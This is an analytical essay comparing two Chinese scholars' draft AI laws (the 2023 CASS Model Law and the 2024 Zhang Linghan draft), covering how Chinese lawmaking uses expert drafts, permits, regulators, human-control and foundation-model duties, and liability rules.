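# Chinese legal scholars' draft AI laws and what they show about independent policy debate

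## How scholars' drafts enter Chinese lawmaking

China has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It regulates AI through narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, most of which come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In June 2023 the State Council, China's central government, announced that it would prepare a national AI law. It has never published a text, but legal scholars have published several drafts of their own. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body directly under the State Council, released a Model Artificial Intelligence Law in August 2023. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and six co-drafters released another bill in March 2024. Both are expert drafts, also known as scholars' drafts, which are complete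 bills that academics write and publish as a reference for lawmakers. They have no legal status.

The Communist Party has final say over important legislation in China, yet scholars published competing drafts of a major AI law before the government had released its own. Chinese debate on AI policy may have some independence, or expert drafts may be an ordinary way for the state to collect advice. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how Chinese laws are made.

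### From work plan to statute

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has almost 3,000 delegates and meets for about ten days a year. Its Standing Committee, with around 170 members, passes most national laws. A bill goes through planning, drafting, deliberation and a vote, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature.

In the planning stage, a proposed law gets onto a list of legislative projects. The Standing Committee works from a five-year plan and yearly plans. Its permanent legal staff, the Legislative Affairs Commission, draws up these plans by collecting proposals and ranking them by urgency and readiness. The current five-year plan dates from September 2023 and runs to 2028. It has 79 top-priority projects, 51 lower-priority ones and about a dozen topics for possible legislation, according to NPC Observer (2023). The State Council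 has its own yearly legislative work plan for the bills it intends to send to the Standing Committee.

Each project then gets a lead drafting body, most often a ministry or agency under the State Council, an NPC committee or the Legislative Affairs Commission. Drafting can take years. The lead body asks other agencies, companies and experts for opinions, revises, and asks again. Some ministries publish a draft for comment before the bill reaches the legislature.

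The Standing Committee normally considers a bill in three readings, each at a separate session. Between readings, the legislative staff and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee collect comments, now usually including comments from the public, and revise the text, taking the Party leadership's views into account. The bill passes if a simple majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it, and the president then signs it. For the 51 bills that went through this process in the previous five-year term, the average time from first reading to passage was about ten months. If a law takes many years, then, most of the delay probably comes before the first reading, when the process is least visible to outsiders.

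Only one bill in the Standing Committee's history has failed to win a majority in the final vote, and the committee has shelved four others indefinitely, but a bill's text can still change between readings. In 2023, a proposed amendment would have punished clothing or speech "detrimental to the spirit of the Chinese people". The consultation drew almost 126,000 comments, and later drafts left the language out, according to NPC Observer's *"Invisible Legislators" at the Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature*. The AI law has no official draft on which the public could comment in this way.

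### What the State Council announced in 2023

Accounts of the announcement differ on its date, and some overstate its content. The State Council (2023) released its work plan on Tuesday, 6 June, and Caixin Global (2023), a business news outlet, reported the same date. Graham Webster, in the introduction to *Forum* (2023), a collection of comments on the CASS draft from Stanford University's DigiChina project, put the announcement in May, but the June date is correct. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) covered a separate plan, the Standing Committee's own, on 29 May.

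The State Council's 2023 legislative plan put the AI law among 34 bills that it would "prepare to submit" (预备提请) to the Standing Committee, rather than among the 17 that it planned to submit. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, names a ministry or agency responsible for drafting each of the 17 bills, but names none for the 34. The AI law is listed between a radio and television law and a law on pharmacists.

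That entry sets no deadline. Feng (2023) nonetheless told readers of the *South China Morning Post* to expect a draft ready for review within the year, and counted more than 50 measures up for review, roughly the total for the two groups combined. People who later spoke of "delay" were often judging the government by this press reading, though it had promised only preparation. The lack of a drafting body probably also left more room for outsiders, since no ministry yet had its own text to defend.

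### Where scholars come in

The best description of how officials use scholars is *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. It covers the CAC's regulations, which are a step below national laws. According to Sheehan, the CAC has long experience of controlling online content but limited legal and technical expertise in AI, so it relies on outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. Some comment in conversation or at a workshop, others write commissioned reports, and a few draft clauses, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small group". Regulators do not always publish the membership of these groups, so it can be hard to tell whether a scholar who comments on a rule also helped to write it.

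Publishing a whole bill is a more visible route, and apparently a normal one. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported in its coverage of the March 2024 draft that scholars usually provide two or three proposed drafts before an important law passes, and that everyone in the drafting group had taken part in legislative work before. If multiple drafts are usual, the existence of rival drafts is weak evidence of dissent. According to Webster, some such drafts feed directly into the official bill, but sometimes the whole effort falters.

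The Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute, is the precedent for a scholars' draft stalling. In 2003 the State Council office responsible for "informatization", the spread of information technology through government and the economy, commissioned a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led by the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua, to work on personal information protection. The team studied foreign laws, finished an experts' draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006, but the official draft did not appear until 2020.

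Zhou explained the gap in a 2021 interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History*. A government reorganisation in 2008 moved the office's work to a ministry bureau, and the project lost momentum. The problem was also less pressing then, because cloud computing and big data had only just emerged. Pressure grew later through cases such as that of Xu Yuyu, a student from a poor family who died after fraudsters used her personal information to steal her tuition money. Zhou described the process as "top-down" both times, driven by central leaders.

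By the time the push came, Webster writes, technology and law had changed so much that the 2005 draft was no longer usable, and little of it is visible in the 2021 law. The earlier draft, as the law firm Hunton summarised it, required anyone collecting or processing personal data to register first. The bill that Zhou Hanhua discussed in 2021 relied much more on companies auditing themselves, with regulators demanding stricter audits where they saw high risk.

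Zhou still advised on the later law, but Mingli Shi, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalls that he had argued for a dedicated data protection agency. The law instead gave the CAC a coordinating role and left supervision spread over several bodies. This is only one case, but it shows that an official commission does not guarantee that a draft will become law.

### Tracing scholars' influence on earlier AI rules

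Sheehan's two Carnegie papers are the most detailed attempt to find out whether academics shaped China's AI rules. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements, then looks for the first appearance of each in state media, scholarship or policy documents. He also talked to people who had advised on the drafting. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) presents the results as a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of the Party and its leader Xi Jinping, a "world of ideas" made up of scholars, journalists and companies, and finally the bureaucracy. Sheehan argues that most of the shaping of AI rules happens in the last two layers.

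Sheehan's strongest case is Article 20 of the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which requires companies to protect workers whose shifts and pay an algorithm sets. Labour rights are largely outside the CAC's usual work of content control. Sheehan traced the clause to sociologists, among them Sun Ping of CASS, who had spent years surveying food-delivery riders. A magazine drew on their work in September 2020 for an exposé of riders breaking traffic laws, and dying, to meet the apps' delivery times. The article went viral, seven agencies issued guidance the following July, and the CAC then addressed the issue in its regulation. The sequence of dates alone would not establish the cause, but advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the clause.

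There is less evidence about the origins of the algorithm registry, a database in which companies must file information about algorithms that can sway public opinion. The earliest public call for one that Sheehan found came from the legal scholar Liu Deliang in 2016, after a scandal over medical advertisements on the search engine Baidu. But during the CAC's consultations another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and China has long required people to register things, from construction projects to websites. Sheehan does not claim to know which of these mattered. In 2020, the research arm of the technology company Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" as a replacement for "deepfakes". The CAC adopted the term less than two years later, but Sheehan calls it "a mystery" how the term got into the draft.

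The CAC softened its 2023 rules on generative AI after public criticism of the April draft. Zou and Zhang (2025) compared that draft with the final July version in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. The final rules cover only services offered to the public, and they drop a duty to fine-tune a model within three months of discovering unlawful output. Zou and Zhang link the changes to feedback from companies, academics and others during the consultation, so it is impossible to isolate the scholars' influence.

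Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, would give the scholars less credit. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the state had its own reasons to be lenient: the economy was weak, the United States was restricting chip exports, and the state was both an investor in AI companies and a customer of them. She sees the final rules mainly as a signal of support for the industry. The two explanations are compatible, since officials who already wanted looser rules would have found the scholars' arguments useful. In that case, the arguments may have affected the details of the rules more than their overall direction.

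All these cases involve agency rules, which regulators can finish within months. A national law takes years and involves more people, so scholars' success with the CAC may not carry over.

### Four tests

Calling the AI law drafts "independent" or "influential" runs together several claims that need different evidence.

1. **Did the authors act without official commission or clearance?** Working at a state institution does not settle this, since most Chinese legal scholars do. The relevant facts are who asked for the draft, who paid for it and who approved its publication. Private clearance may leave no public trace.
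2. **Do the drafts disagree with each other?** The disagreement has to be about substance, such as which models need a permit or who pays for harm. Different chapter headings would not count.
3. **Do they disagree with official policy?** A draft that fills a gap in existing rules is a weaker case than one that contradicts a position the government has already taken.
4. **Did they change any rule?** Similar wording in a later rule is suggestive. Testimony from the people who drafted the rule, as with Article 20, is much better.

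Scholars with an official commission do not always have more influence on the law than those without one. The 2005 privacy draft was officially commissioned but had little effect on the law. The sociologists who studied delivery riders drafted no rule for the government, yet their findings helped produce a binding clause.

### Bounded consultation

The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren (2011) argue in *Authoritarian Deliberation* that authoritarian rule in China combines concentrated power with influence through discussion. On their reading, argument in Chinese policy debate can be real without being independent. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) defines deliberation as persuasion by reasons, without threats or payment, and distinguishes it from democracy, which gives people some power over decisions that affect them. A government can therefore allow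 deliberation without democracy. Officials choose which problems are open for discussion and where, try to stop the discussion from spreading to other topics, and make the decision themselves. They gain information and some legitimacy from the process.

Most of their evidence is local, such as budget forums in the city of Wenling and citizens' juries on petitions in Haining, so it gives only weak support for applying the idea to national legislation. Still, the idea fits Sheehan's description of the AI debate fairly well. He found the debate "unusually lively and open", perhaps because the questions are technical and new and no ministry has spent decades defending its authority over them. He also found that participants stay within political limits, and that nobody will consider a proposal that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes.

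Bounded consultation is hard to distinguish from independent debate because both would produce much of the same behavior. In either case, scholars would publish rival bills, argue about permits and liability, and occasionally get a clause adopted. Even criticism of current policy is consistent with both, as long as officials regard the question as open.

Better evidence would include who first raised the idea of an AI law. The State Council listed the law two months before the first expert draft appeared, which suggests bounded consultation, although less strongly if the drafters had already been pressing a reluctant government for such a law. It would also help to know whether scholars keep arguing for a position after officials have decided against it, and what happens to their careers and publications if they do.

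The content of the drafts also matters, especially any limits on the state. Sheehan observes that China's existing rules protect citizens from companies but give them no comparable protection from the party-state. An expert draft that gave people enforceable claims against police use of AI would be hard to explain as consultation within approved bounds. The delivery riders' case suggests where those bounds lie, since regulators took up the riders' grievances but police detained strike leaders. A draft without claims against the police would be harder to interpret, because a scholar who leaves out police surveillance may be afraid to raise it or may agree with the government.

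## The Academy of Social Sciences draft of August 2023

### Who wrote it

Zhou Hui, who led the team, is deputy director of the CASS research office for cyber and information law and chaired a project there on AI ethics and regulation, according to Webster. The team released version 1.0 in August 2023, the month the CAC's rules on generative AI took effect. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has a research group in the byline instead of individuals. The group was surveying China's system of AI ethics review and regulation for one of the academy's "major national condition" research projects.

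The draft therefore had fairly loose state backing. The project's title refers to a survey of existing arrangements, not a bill. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, calls the drafters "non-governmental experts". That is right in the sense that no ministry wrote the text, but the drafters had close ties to government. Those who worked on version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

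Some of the team were interested in regulating AI before the State Council's announcement. *人工智能法*, a set of short essays on the proposed law by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), cites a 2021 book on AI governance by Zhou Hui, Xu Jiujiu and Zhu Yue. All three also co-wrote *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), which has 30 authors. The 2021 book doesn't show that they were already pressing for a national law.

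The explanatory note to version 1.0 described the draft as a reference for legislative work and promised a version 2.0. Wang Jun, another author, defended the draft on commercial grounds, arguing that consumers' distrust was holding the industry back and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment".

Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, about three weeks after the first version. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes an update that deals with safety and the division of responsibilities, and mentions no new institution or regulatory tool. Version 1.1 presumably kept the permit system and the single regulator, since version 2.0 still had both.

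### Permits and the negative list

The draft's main regulatory tool is a negative list of AI products and services. Anyone who wants to develop or release something on the list needs a government permit first, while filing is enough for everything else. Johanna Costigan, a writer who commented on the draft for DigiChina, described the listed items as "off-limits", but Article 24 allows them with a permit. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, pointed out in the same forum that the draft has no list of banned applications.

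Under Article 23, the national AI regulator leads the drafting of the list and updates it periodically. It must consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and the harm to national security, the public interest, the economic order or the rights of individuals and organisations if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI. These criteria fit sabotage and misuse better than a model that causes harm without an attacker. The regulator could still list such a model because of its economic importance.

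An applicant for a permit must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, so a foreign company could not hold a permit itself and would have to work through such an entity. The applicant needs specialist staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. It also needs systems for data security and ethics review, "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and adequate premises and funds.

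The application must include a safety assessment report and log summaries from the technical safeguards. These requirements make more sense for a finished product than for a permit to begin research, when there is not yet a model to assess, but the draft applies them to both.

The regulator makes a preliminary check within 10 working days. If the papers are complete, it must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, though its head can approve a 10-day extension. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing.

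Each permit covers a fixed period and scope. Under Article 29, the holder must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. A company that updates its models every few months could face almost continuous review, depending on how large a change in risk the regulator would tolerate.

The regulator must take two steps to revoke a permit. After a major security incident, or repeated incidents or penalties, it can suspend the permit and set a deadline for corrections. It can then revoke the permit if the company misses the deadline or has another incident or penalty. Outsiders have a small role. Anyone can report unlawful work on listed AI or ask the regulator to explain a listed project, and the regulator must respond "promptly".

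The filing requirements are much lighter. A provider whose product is not on the list has 10 working days after launch to submit its contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm, and a safety self-assessment. If the file is complete, the authority registers it within 30 working days and issues a number. Developers who don't offer their AI to others don't have to file.

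How strict these rules would be depends on what goes on the list, which the draft leaves open. Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list might still hold back the technology. Article 23 does give criteria for the list, but they are so broad that they would hardly constrain a regulator, so Shi's claim that the draft has no criteria is only a little too strong.

In an essay on version 2.0 in the collection by Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui responds that a permit list is more predictable than risk grades. AI changes quickly, and if the law graded its risks by unclear standards, companies could not plan and their compliance costs would rise. With a list, a company can look up whether it needs a permit.

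The draft's list helps companies only once it exists and only while it stays fairly stable. Article 73 would require the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect, but it requires only prompt publication for later revisions, with no notice period. The regulator could add a kind of model to the list while a company was halfway through developing one, and the draft has no transitional rule for this case.

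### A National AI Office

Article 12 would create a National AI Office, responsible for both AI development and AI management, with counterparts in the provinces and larger cities. The office would write rules, organise standards, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations. It would also run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under supervision with reduced liability.

The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing the water", in which several agencies claim authority over the same area. Shi doubted that a new agency would be enough, since the CAC coordinates privacy regulation but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and sector regulators each still supervise part of it. Shi thought the new office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law would also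 have to limit the authority of existing agencies.

The draft meets only the first of these conditions. Articles 51 and 61 give the office power to investigate and fine, but Article 12 tells other departments to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities", which leaves their authority intact. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, saw a more basic problem. Before lawmakers can define the new regulator's jurisdiction, they must decide which harms from AI existing laws cannot handle, and the draft doesn't attempt this.

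Still, the office is probably the draft's boldest departure from current practice, because the CAC issues most of China's AI rules and would lose influence to it. The scholars were not openly defying a settled policy, though, since the State Council had not yet named a body to draft the law, let alone one to enforce it.

### Frontier risk

Several articles bear on frontier risk, meaning serious harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 4 makes it a general principle that humans can always supervise and control AI. Article 50 applies part of this principle by requiring providers of AI on the negative list to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs by itself.

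Article 50 would require only providers, who offer AI to others, to guarantee that people could take over. A developer that built a listed model and used it only in-house would need human-supervision staff and technical safeguards to get its permit. It would also have to keep technical documents, run a quality management system and assess safety. But it would not have to guarantee that people could take over, which is a significant gap if a model can do damage before release.

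Article 43 covers developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, whether or not the models are on the negative list. Such a developer must:

- manage risks to national security, the public interest, people's rights and the economic order
- set up systems for managing the model and its data
- write fair rules for those who build on the model, and not abuse a dominant market position
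- help those companies meet their own legal duties
- cut off any that seriously break the law
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year

The independent body could bring in people with no stake in releasing the model. But the developer sets it up, and the article gives it no power to see particular records or to stop a training run. The yearly report has no required contents either, so a developer could comply without disclosing any test results.

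Under Article 34, if a security incident reveals a problem that arose during development, the developer must warn every other provider that uses the AI and suspend it until the problem is fixed. For foundation models, this rule may matter more than the yearly report, because one flaw can spread to many products. Article 52 requires a security review for any development or provision of AI that may affect national security, and makes the reviewers' decision final.

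The draft never defines "foundation model". It defines AI, developers, providers and users, but sets no threshold of computing power, size or number of users by which a small laboratory could determine whether it needs an oversight body. Chen also criticised the draft for not treating open-source models separately, since they often come from researchers who lack the resources for continuing compliance work. The definition of a provider makes this worse by including anyone who offers AI to the public, even without a commercial purpose. By contrast, the March 2024 scholars' draft excludes free open-source models, as AI Safety in China noted.

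Commentators disagreed about how much these provisions reveal. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took the articles on foundation models and human control as further evidence that expert views in China and abroad were converging on frontier risk. Costigan instead praised the CASS team for writing usable rules about transparency and responsibility. She contrasted the draft with the 2023 open letters in which Western technology leaders called for a pause in AI development or warned of extinction. She thought those letters drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing.

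The human control provisions support Jason Zhou's reading best. Article 43 supports it less than it appears to, because much of it follows Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Since 2021, Article 58 has required large internet platforms to set up supervisory bodies made up mainly of outsiders, stop serving serious violators and publish social responsibility reports. The drafters may have been treating foundation models as the next powerful platforms rather than as a possible source of catastrophe. Article 14 lists forbidden content in some detail, from subversion to pornography, but no article names a dangerous capability such as helping to make a biological weapon.

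Concordia AI organised the English translation, and Jason Zhou was one of its editors. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and the translators chose between the two according to context. The articles on human control don't depend on that choice. The draft is fairly good evidence that the drafters wanted people to stay in control of AI, but weak evidence that they were worried about extreme risks.

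### Liability and penalties

Under Article 66, developers or providers that have not fulfilled their duties under the law must pay compensation if their AI infringes someone's personal rights and causes damage, unless they can prove that they were not at fault. This presumption of fault applies to all AI, while the March 2024 scholars' draft reserves it for critical AI.

The presumption may help victims less than it seems to. The article doesn't settle who must prove that the company failed in its duties. If the victim must, most of the difficulty remains, because the company usually holds the evidence. A company that can show it took proper care owes nothing under this article, even if its model did serious harm that nobody foresaw. The article also has no rule for dividing damages between a developer and a provider. The draft doesn't require insurance or set up a compensation fund, so after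 a very large accident victims could recover only what the company could pay.

Article 61 sets two tiers of administrative fines. For an ordinary violation, the regulator orders corrections, confiscates illegal gains and can suspend the service. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases the maximum is RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible can be fined up to RMB 1 million. Working without a permit also carries a fine of up to 4% of revenue.

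These fines cover violations of Articles 34 to 51, which include the duties on foundation models and human takeover. They don't cover the general principle of human control in Article 4 or, more surprisingly, the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release. The omission of Article 33 may be a numbering mistake, since the penalty for working without a permit refers to Article 32, on requests for clarification, when the ban is in Article 24.

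Article 69 softens the penalties considerably. If a company's compliance system passes an evaluation, the regulator treats its violation as minor and waives the punishment, and the article makes no exception for serious cases. If the violation is a crime, prosecutors may decide not to charge the company or may recommend a lighter sentence. This gives companies a reason to invest in compliance, but it could also let a company with a well-documented compliance system escape the largest fines after a serious failure. Victims could still sue under Article 66.

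The draft is more lenient towards state agencies. Article 22 encourages them to try out AI in public services and administration, and Article 70 leaves it to their superiors or the AI regulator to correct them if they neglect their duties. Article 66 covers only developers and providers. If police used another organisation's facial recognition system and wrongly detained someone because of an error, that person would have no claim against the police under that article.

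## The March 2024 scholars' draft and where the two differ

### Seven drafters

On 16 March 2024, days after the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act, a second group of scholars launched its own bill in Beijing. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles, compared with 73 in the first CASS draft. Six of the seven drafters are academics at different universities: Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry.

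Zhang Linghan led the group. According to her university profile, she was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. She also sits on expert committees at the industry ministry and the police ministry, and has advised for years on Chinese legislation about algorithms, platforms and data. The unofficial bill evidently didn't hurt her career, since by February 2026 she was dean of her university's School of Artificial Intelligence and Law, as Li (2026) reported in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*.

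The published text of the 2024 draft lists a "drafting expert group" and no sponsor, whereas the CASS draft came out of one of the academy's research projects. The 2024 draft therefore appears more independent, although its lead author sits on committees at two ministries and has little need to publish a bill to reach officials.

The drafters wanted above all to help the industry. Zhang argued in *What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?* (2024) that the law should aim to promote development and set general principles for lawmakers to fill in over time. Their draft has 18 articles on promoting AI, compared with eight in the CASS draft. Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, as long as the use differs from the material's original purpose and doesn't unreasonably harm its owner. Cheng explains in Yang and colleagues that Chinese developers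 mostly train on foreign open datasets, partly because copyright makes good Chinese data hard to collect.

### Critical AI

Most of the stricter duties apply to "critical AI". Under Article 50, this includes AI used in critical information infrastructure and AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity. It also includes foundation models above certain thresholds for computing power, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use. Other laws and regulations can add to the list.

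The draft gives no figures for these levels and leaves unclear whether a model must reach all three. If it must, a very powerful unreleased model would not be covered, because it would have no users. Zhang's own summary in Yang and colleagues refers to foundation models above a certain level of capability, which would include such a model.

Regulators decide which AI is critical and publish the results. A provider has seven working days from receiving notice to register on a national platform, and the regulator has 30 working days to record the file or ask for more material. Under Article 51, developers should plan and build security measures alongside the AI. That will be difficult for a model that becomes critical because many people use it, since the notice would arrive after launch.

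Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a dedicated security unit and appoint a person responsible for protection. They must assess the risks at least once a year, either themselves or through an outside firm, then fix any problems and report to the regulator. They also need an emergency plan and a way to warn users about risks.

Article 62 adds checks by the state, including regular assessments, random inspections and tests, outside audits where necessary, and emergency drills. The random tests are probably the most useful, because they let regulators examine a model without relying on the company's account of it. The CASS draft gives its regulator the general task of organising evaluations and audits, but doesn't mention random inspections.

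The 2024 draft is weaker than the CASS draft on human control. The CASS draft requires providers of listed AI to ensure that people can take over at any time. Under Articles 55 and 56 of the 2024 draft, critical AI must have tools that help users supervise it, and companies "may" interrupt its operation when necessary. The 2024 draft also has no equivalent of the CASS draft's supervisory body of outsiders.

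### General AI and value alignment

Article 77 covers "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. Its developers must use "value alignment and other technical means" to make it safe and trustworthy. Value alignment usually means training a model so that its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Developers must also regularly assess the system's safety, taking account of its capabilities and risks, and report the results to the regulator.

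This is the clearest reference to frontier risk in either draft, but its scope is unclear. The Chinese term for general AI (通用人工智能) also translates as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which often means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The draft's definition is much broader and could cover an ordinary chatbot. Article 77 could therefore apply to many developers whose models are too small to be critical AI.

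Article 77 sets no interval for assessments and no standard for passing them. A developer that found a dangerous capability would have to report it, but the article doesn't require the developer to stop training or delay release. It also doesn't specify whose values the model should follow. Chinese regulators might read "value alignment" as including loyalty to official political values, which is a different goal from keeping a model under human control.

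The article on general AI comes last in a chapter on nine "special application scenarios", after medical AI, social media bots, self-driving cars and social credit. This placement suggests that the drafters didn't regard general AI as a uniquely serious problem.

### What the draft leaves out

Article 95 excludes scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. It also excludes the use of AI for personal or family affairs and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

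In the piece by Yang and colleagues, Han Xuzhi defends these exclusions. If the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet its rules on data quality. Han would apply the law only when a product or service eventually reaches third parties or the public. Han also thinks extra duties on providers of open-source models would damage an important part of the industry without achieving much, because providers can't effectively control what others do with the models.

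The argument about control is reasonable for misuse after release, but much less convincing for testing before release, when the developer still has complete control and can decide not to publish. Under Article 95, a company could give away a model that exceeded every threshold for critical AI without having to assess it, register it or report to anyone.

Han's test for research leaves another gap, because a company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally could argue that no product had reached anyone else. The CASS draft would at least require a permit to develop the model if it were on the negative list.

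### Who pays for harm

For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes a provider liable if its product or service causes damage and it failed in its duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes this presumption of fault as applying to developers, but Article 85 mentions only providers. Article 86 makes a developer liable if it failed in its duties, and does not presume that it was at fault.

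Several other rules adjust this basic scheme:

- **Safe harbour (Article 87).** If a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, the victim can send the provider initial evidence and ask it to block prompts or close the account. A provider that fails to act in time shares liability for the additional damage. If it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing, it shares liability with the user even without a notice.
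- **Product liability (Article 88).** Someone injured by a defective AI product can claim from its producer and seller. Under China's Civil Code, a producer's liability for a defect doesn't depend on fault.
- **Punitive damages (Article 89).** The victim can claim these in serious cases if the wrongdoer knew of a significant safety risk and failed to act.
- **Insurance (Article 91).** The victim can claim directly from the insurer, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall. The draft encourages companies to buy insurance but doesn't require it.
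- **Leniency (Article 93).** Authorities may reduce or waive penalties for a company with an effective compliance system. For administrative penalties, it must also cooperate with the investigation, correct the problem and accept punishment.

The safe harbour suits defamatory text or copied images, which a provider can still remove, but it does little to help someone who has already suffered a physical injury.

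### One injury under both drafts

Suppose company A trains a closed foundation model, which it keeps on its own servers, and sells access to company B. B adapts the model into a household assistant. The assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting gas injures the customer.

Under the CASS draft, Company A would need a permit before starting work if its model was on the negative list, and Company B would need one if its assistant was. Otherwise, both would only have to file after launch. Under the 2024 draft, neither would need permission unless another law required it. Both would have to assess the risks before offering their products, and Company A would have to register if regulators had designated its model as critical.

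Under the CASS draft, the customer could claim against both companies if they had breached their duties, and each company could avoid liability by proving it was not at fault.

Under the 2024 draft, the customer would have an easier claim against B. The customer would have to show that B failed in a duty, for example by skipping the risk assessment. If the assistant is itself critical AI, B must instead prove that it was not at fault. The draft doesn't settle whether a product built on a critical model is itself critical.

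Article 90, a special rule for foundation models, makes a model's provider harder to hold liable. If someone builds on a model unlawfully and causes harm, the downstream company or user is liable. The provider shares that liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act. A provider that sells access to thousands of businesses may know very little about any one of them.

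But this rule applies only if someone downstream broke the law. If B did everything correctly and the problem was in A's model, the general rule in Article 85 would presumably apply to A. If the model was critical, A would have to prove that it was not at fault. Read literally, the draft gives A more protection when its business customer is careless than when the customer is careful, which I doubt the drafters intended.

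 The likelier explanation is that they wrote the two articles separately and never reconciled them.

A could also be held liable under product liability rules if a court accepts that a model sold as an online service is a "product". Article 88 mentions only products, while most of the draft refers to "products and services". A and B must sign an agreement covering risk and liability, which could determine how they share the cost between themselves.

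The state could fine the companies as well. If A had annual revenue of RMB 10 billion, the percentage ceiling in a serious case would be RMB 400 million (4%) under the CASS draft and RMB 500 million (5%) under the 2024 draft. None of that money would go to the customer. The 2024 draft's fines apply to a breach of any of its provisions, including the requirement to assess risk before launch.

Suppose that A had instead published the model free of charge and open source. Version 1.0 of the CASS draft has no exemption for this, so A would face the same permit or filing rules and the same claim under Article 66. Under the 2024 draft, almost none of the law would apply to A, because Article 95 excludes free, open-source models. Article 90 separately exempts open-source models from shared liability, even if the provider knew about illegal use, but this seems to matter only for open-source models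 that are not free.

B would still be liable for the product it sells, but if B were small and uninsured, the customer might recover very little. The customer could try to sue A under the ordinary fault rules of the Civil Code, since Article 95 makes only the AI law inapplicable. In that suit, the customer could not rely on a presumption of fault.

### How far the usual contrast holds

Wang and colleagues contrast the CASS draft's "centralized, precautionary framework" with the scholars' "flexible, tiered system". All five of their names also appear in the author list for version 3.0 of the CASS draft, the Model Law, by Zhou and colleagues. They don't seem to favour it, though, since they call the scholars' draft "agile" and describe it as a move away from "rigid regulation". Their contrast is accurate for some provisions but misleading for others.

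| | CASS draft, version 1.0 | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Permit to develop or release listed AI | Only where another law requires it |
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing departments, plus a coordination mechanism |
| Foundation models | Duties for all developers, including outside supervision | Stricter duties above certain levels, including state inspections |
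| General AI | No specific rule | Value alignment and regular safety assessments |
| Free, open-source AI | Covered | Excluded |
| Presumption of fault | Developers and providers of any AI | Providers of critical AI |
| Percentage ceiling on fines | 4% of revenue | 5% of revenue |

The difference over permits is probably smaller in practice than on paper. Article 49 of the 2024 draft recognises licences required by other laws or by State Council regulations, so the government could later add a permit for the largest models without amending the AI law. Registration can also turn into approval. McLellan, Leung and Qu report in *Regulating AI in China* (2024) that regulators already treat the filing of generative AI models more like licensing, accepting a filing only once they are satisfied that the model is safe. They could treat the registration of critical AI the same way.

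The contrast over centralisation is better supported. The 2024 draft leaves each department in charge of AI within its own field, which preserves the overlapping authority that the CASS team wanted to end. Cheng reports in Yang and colleagues that companies already struggle with overlapping model assessments and ethics reviews. She calls for a unified review system and clearly identified regulators, but also wants the law to leave room for later institutional reform. The draft she co-wrote does more to leave that room than to unify reviews and clarify who regulates.

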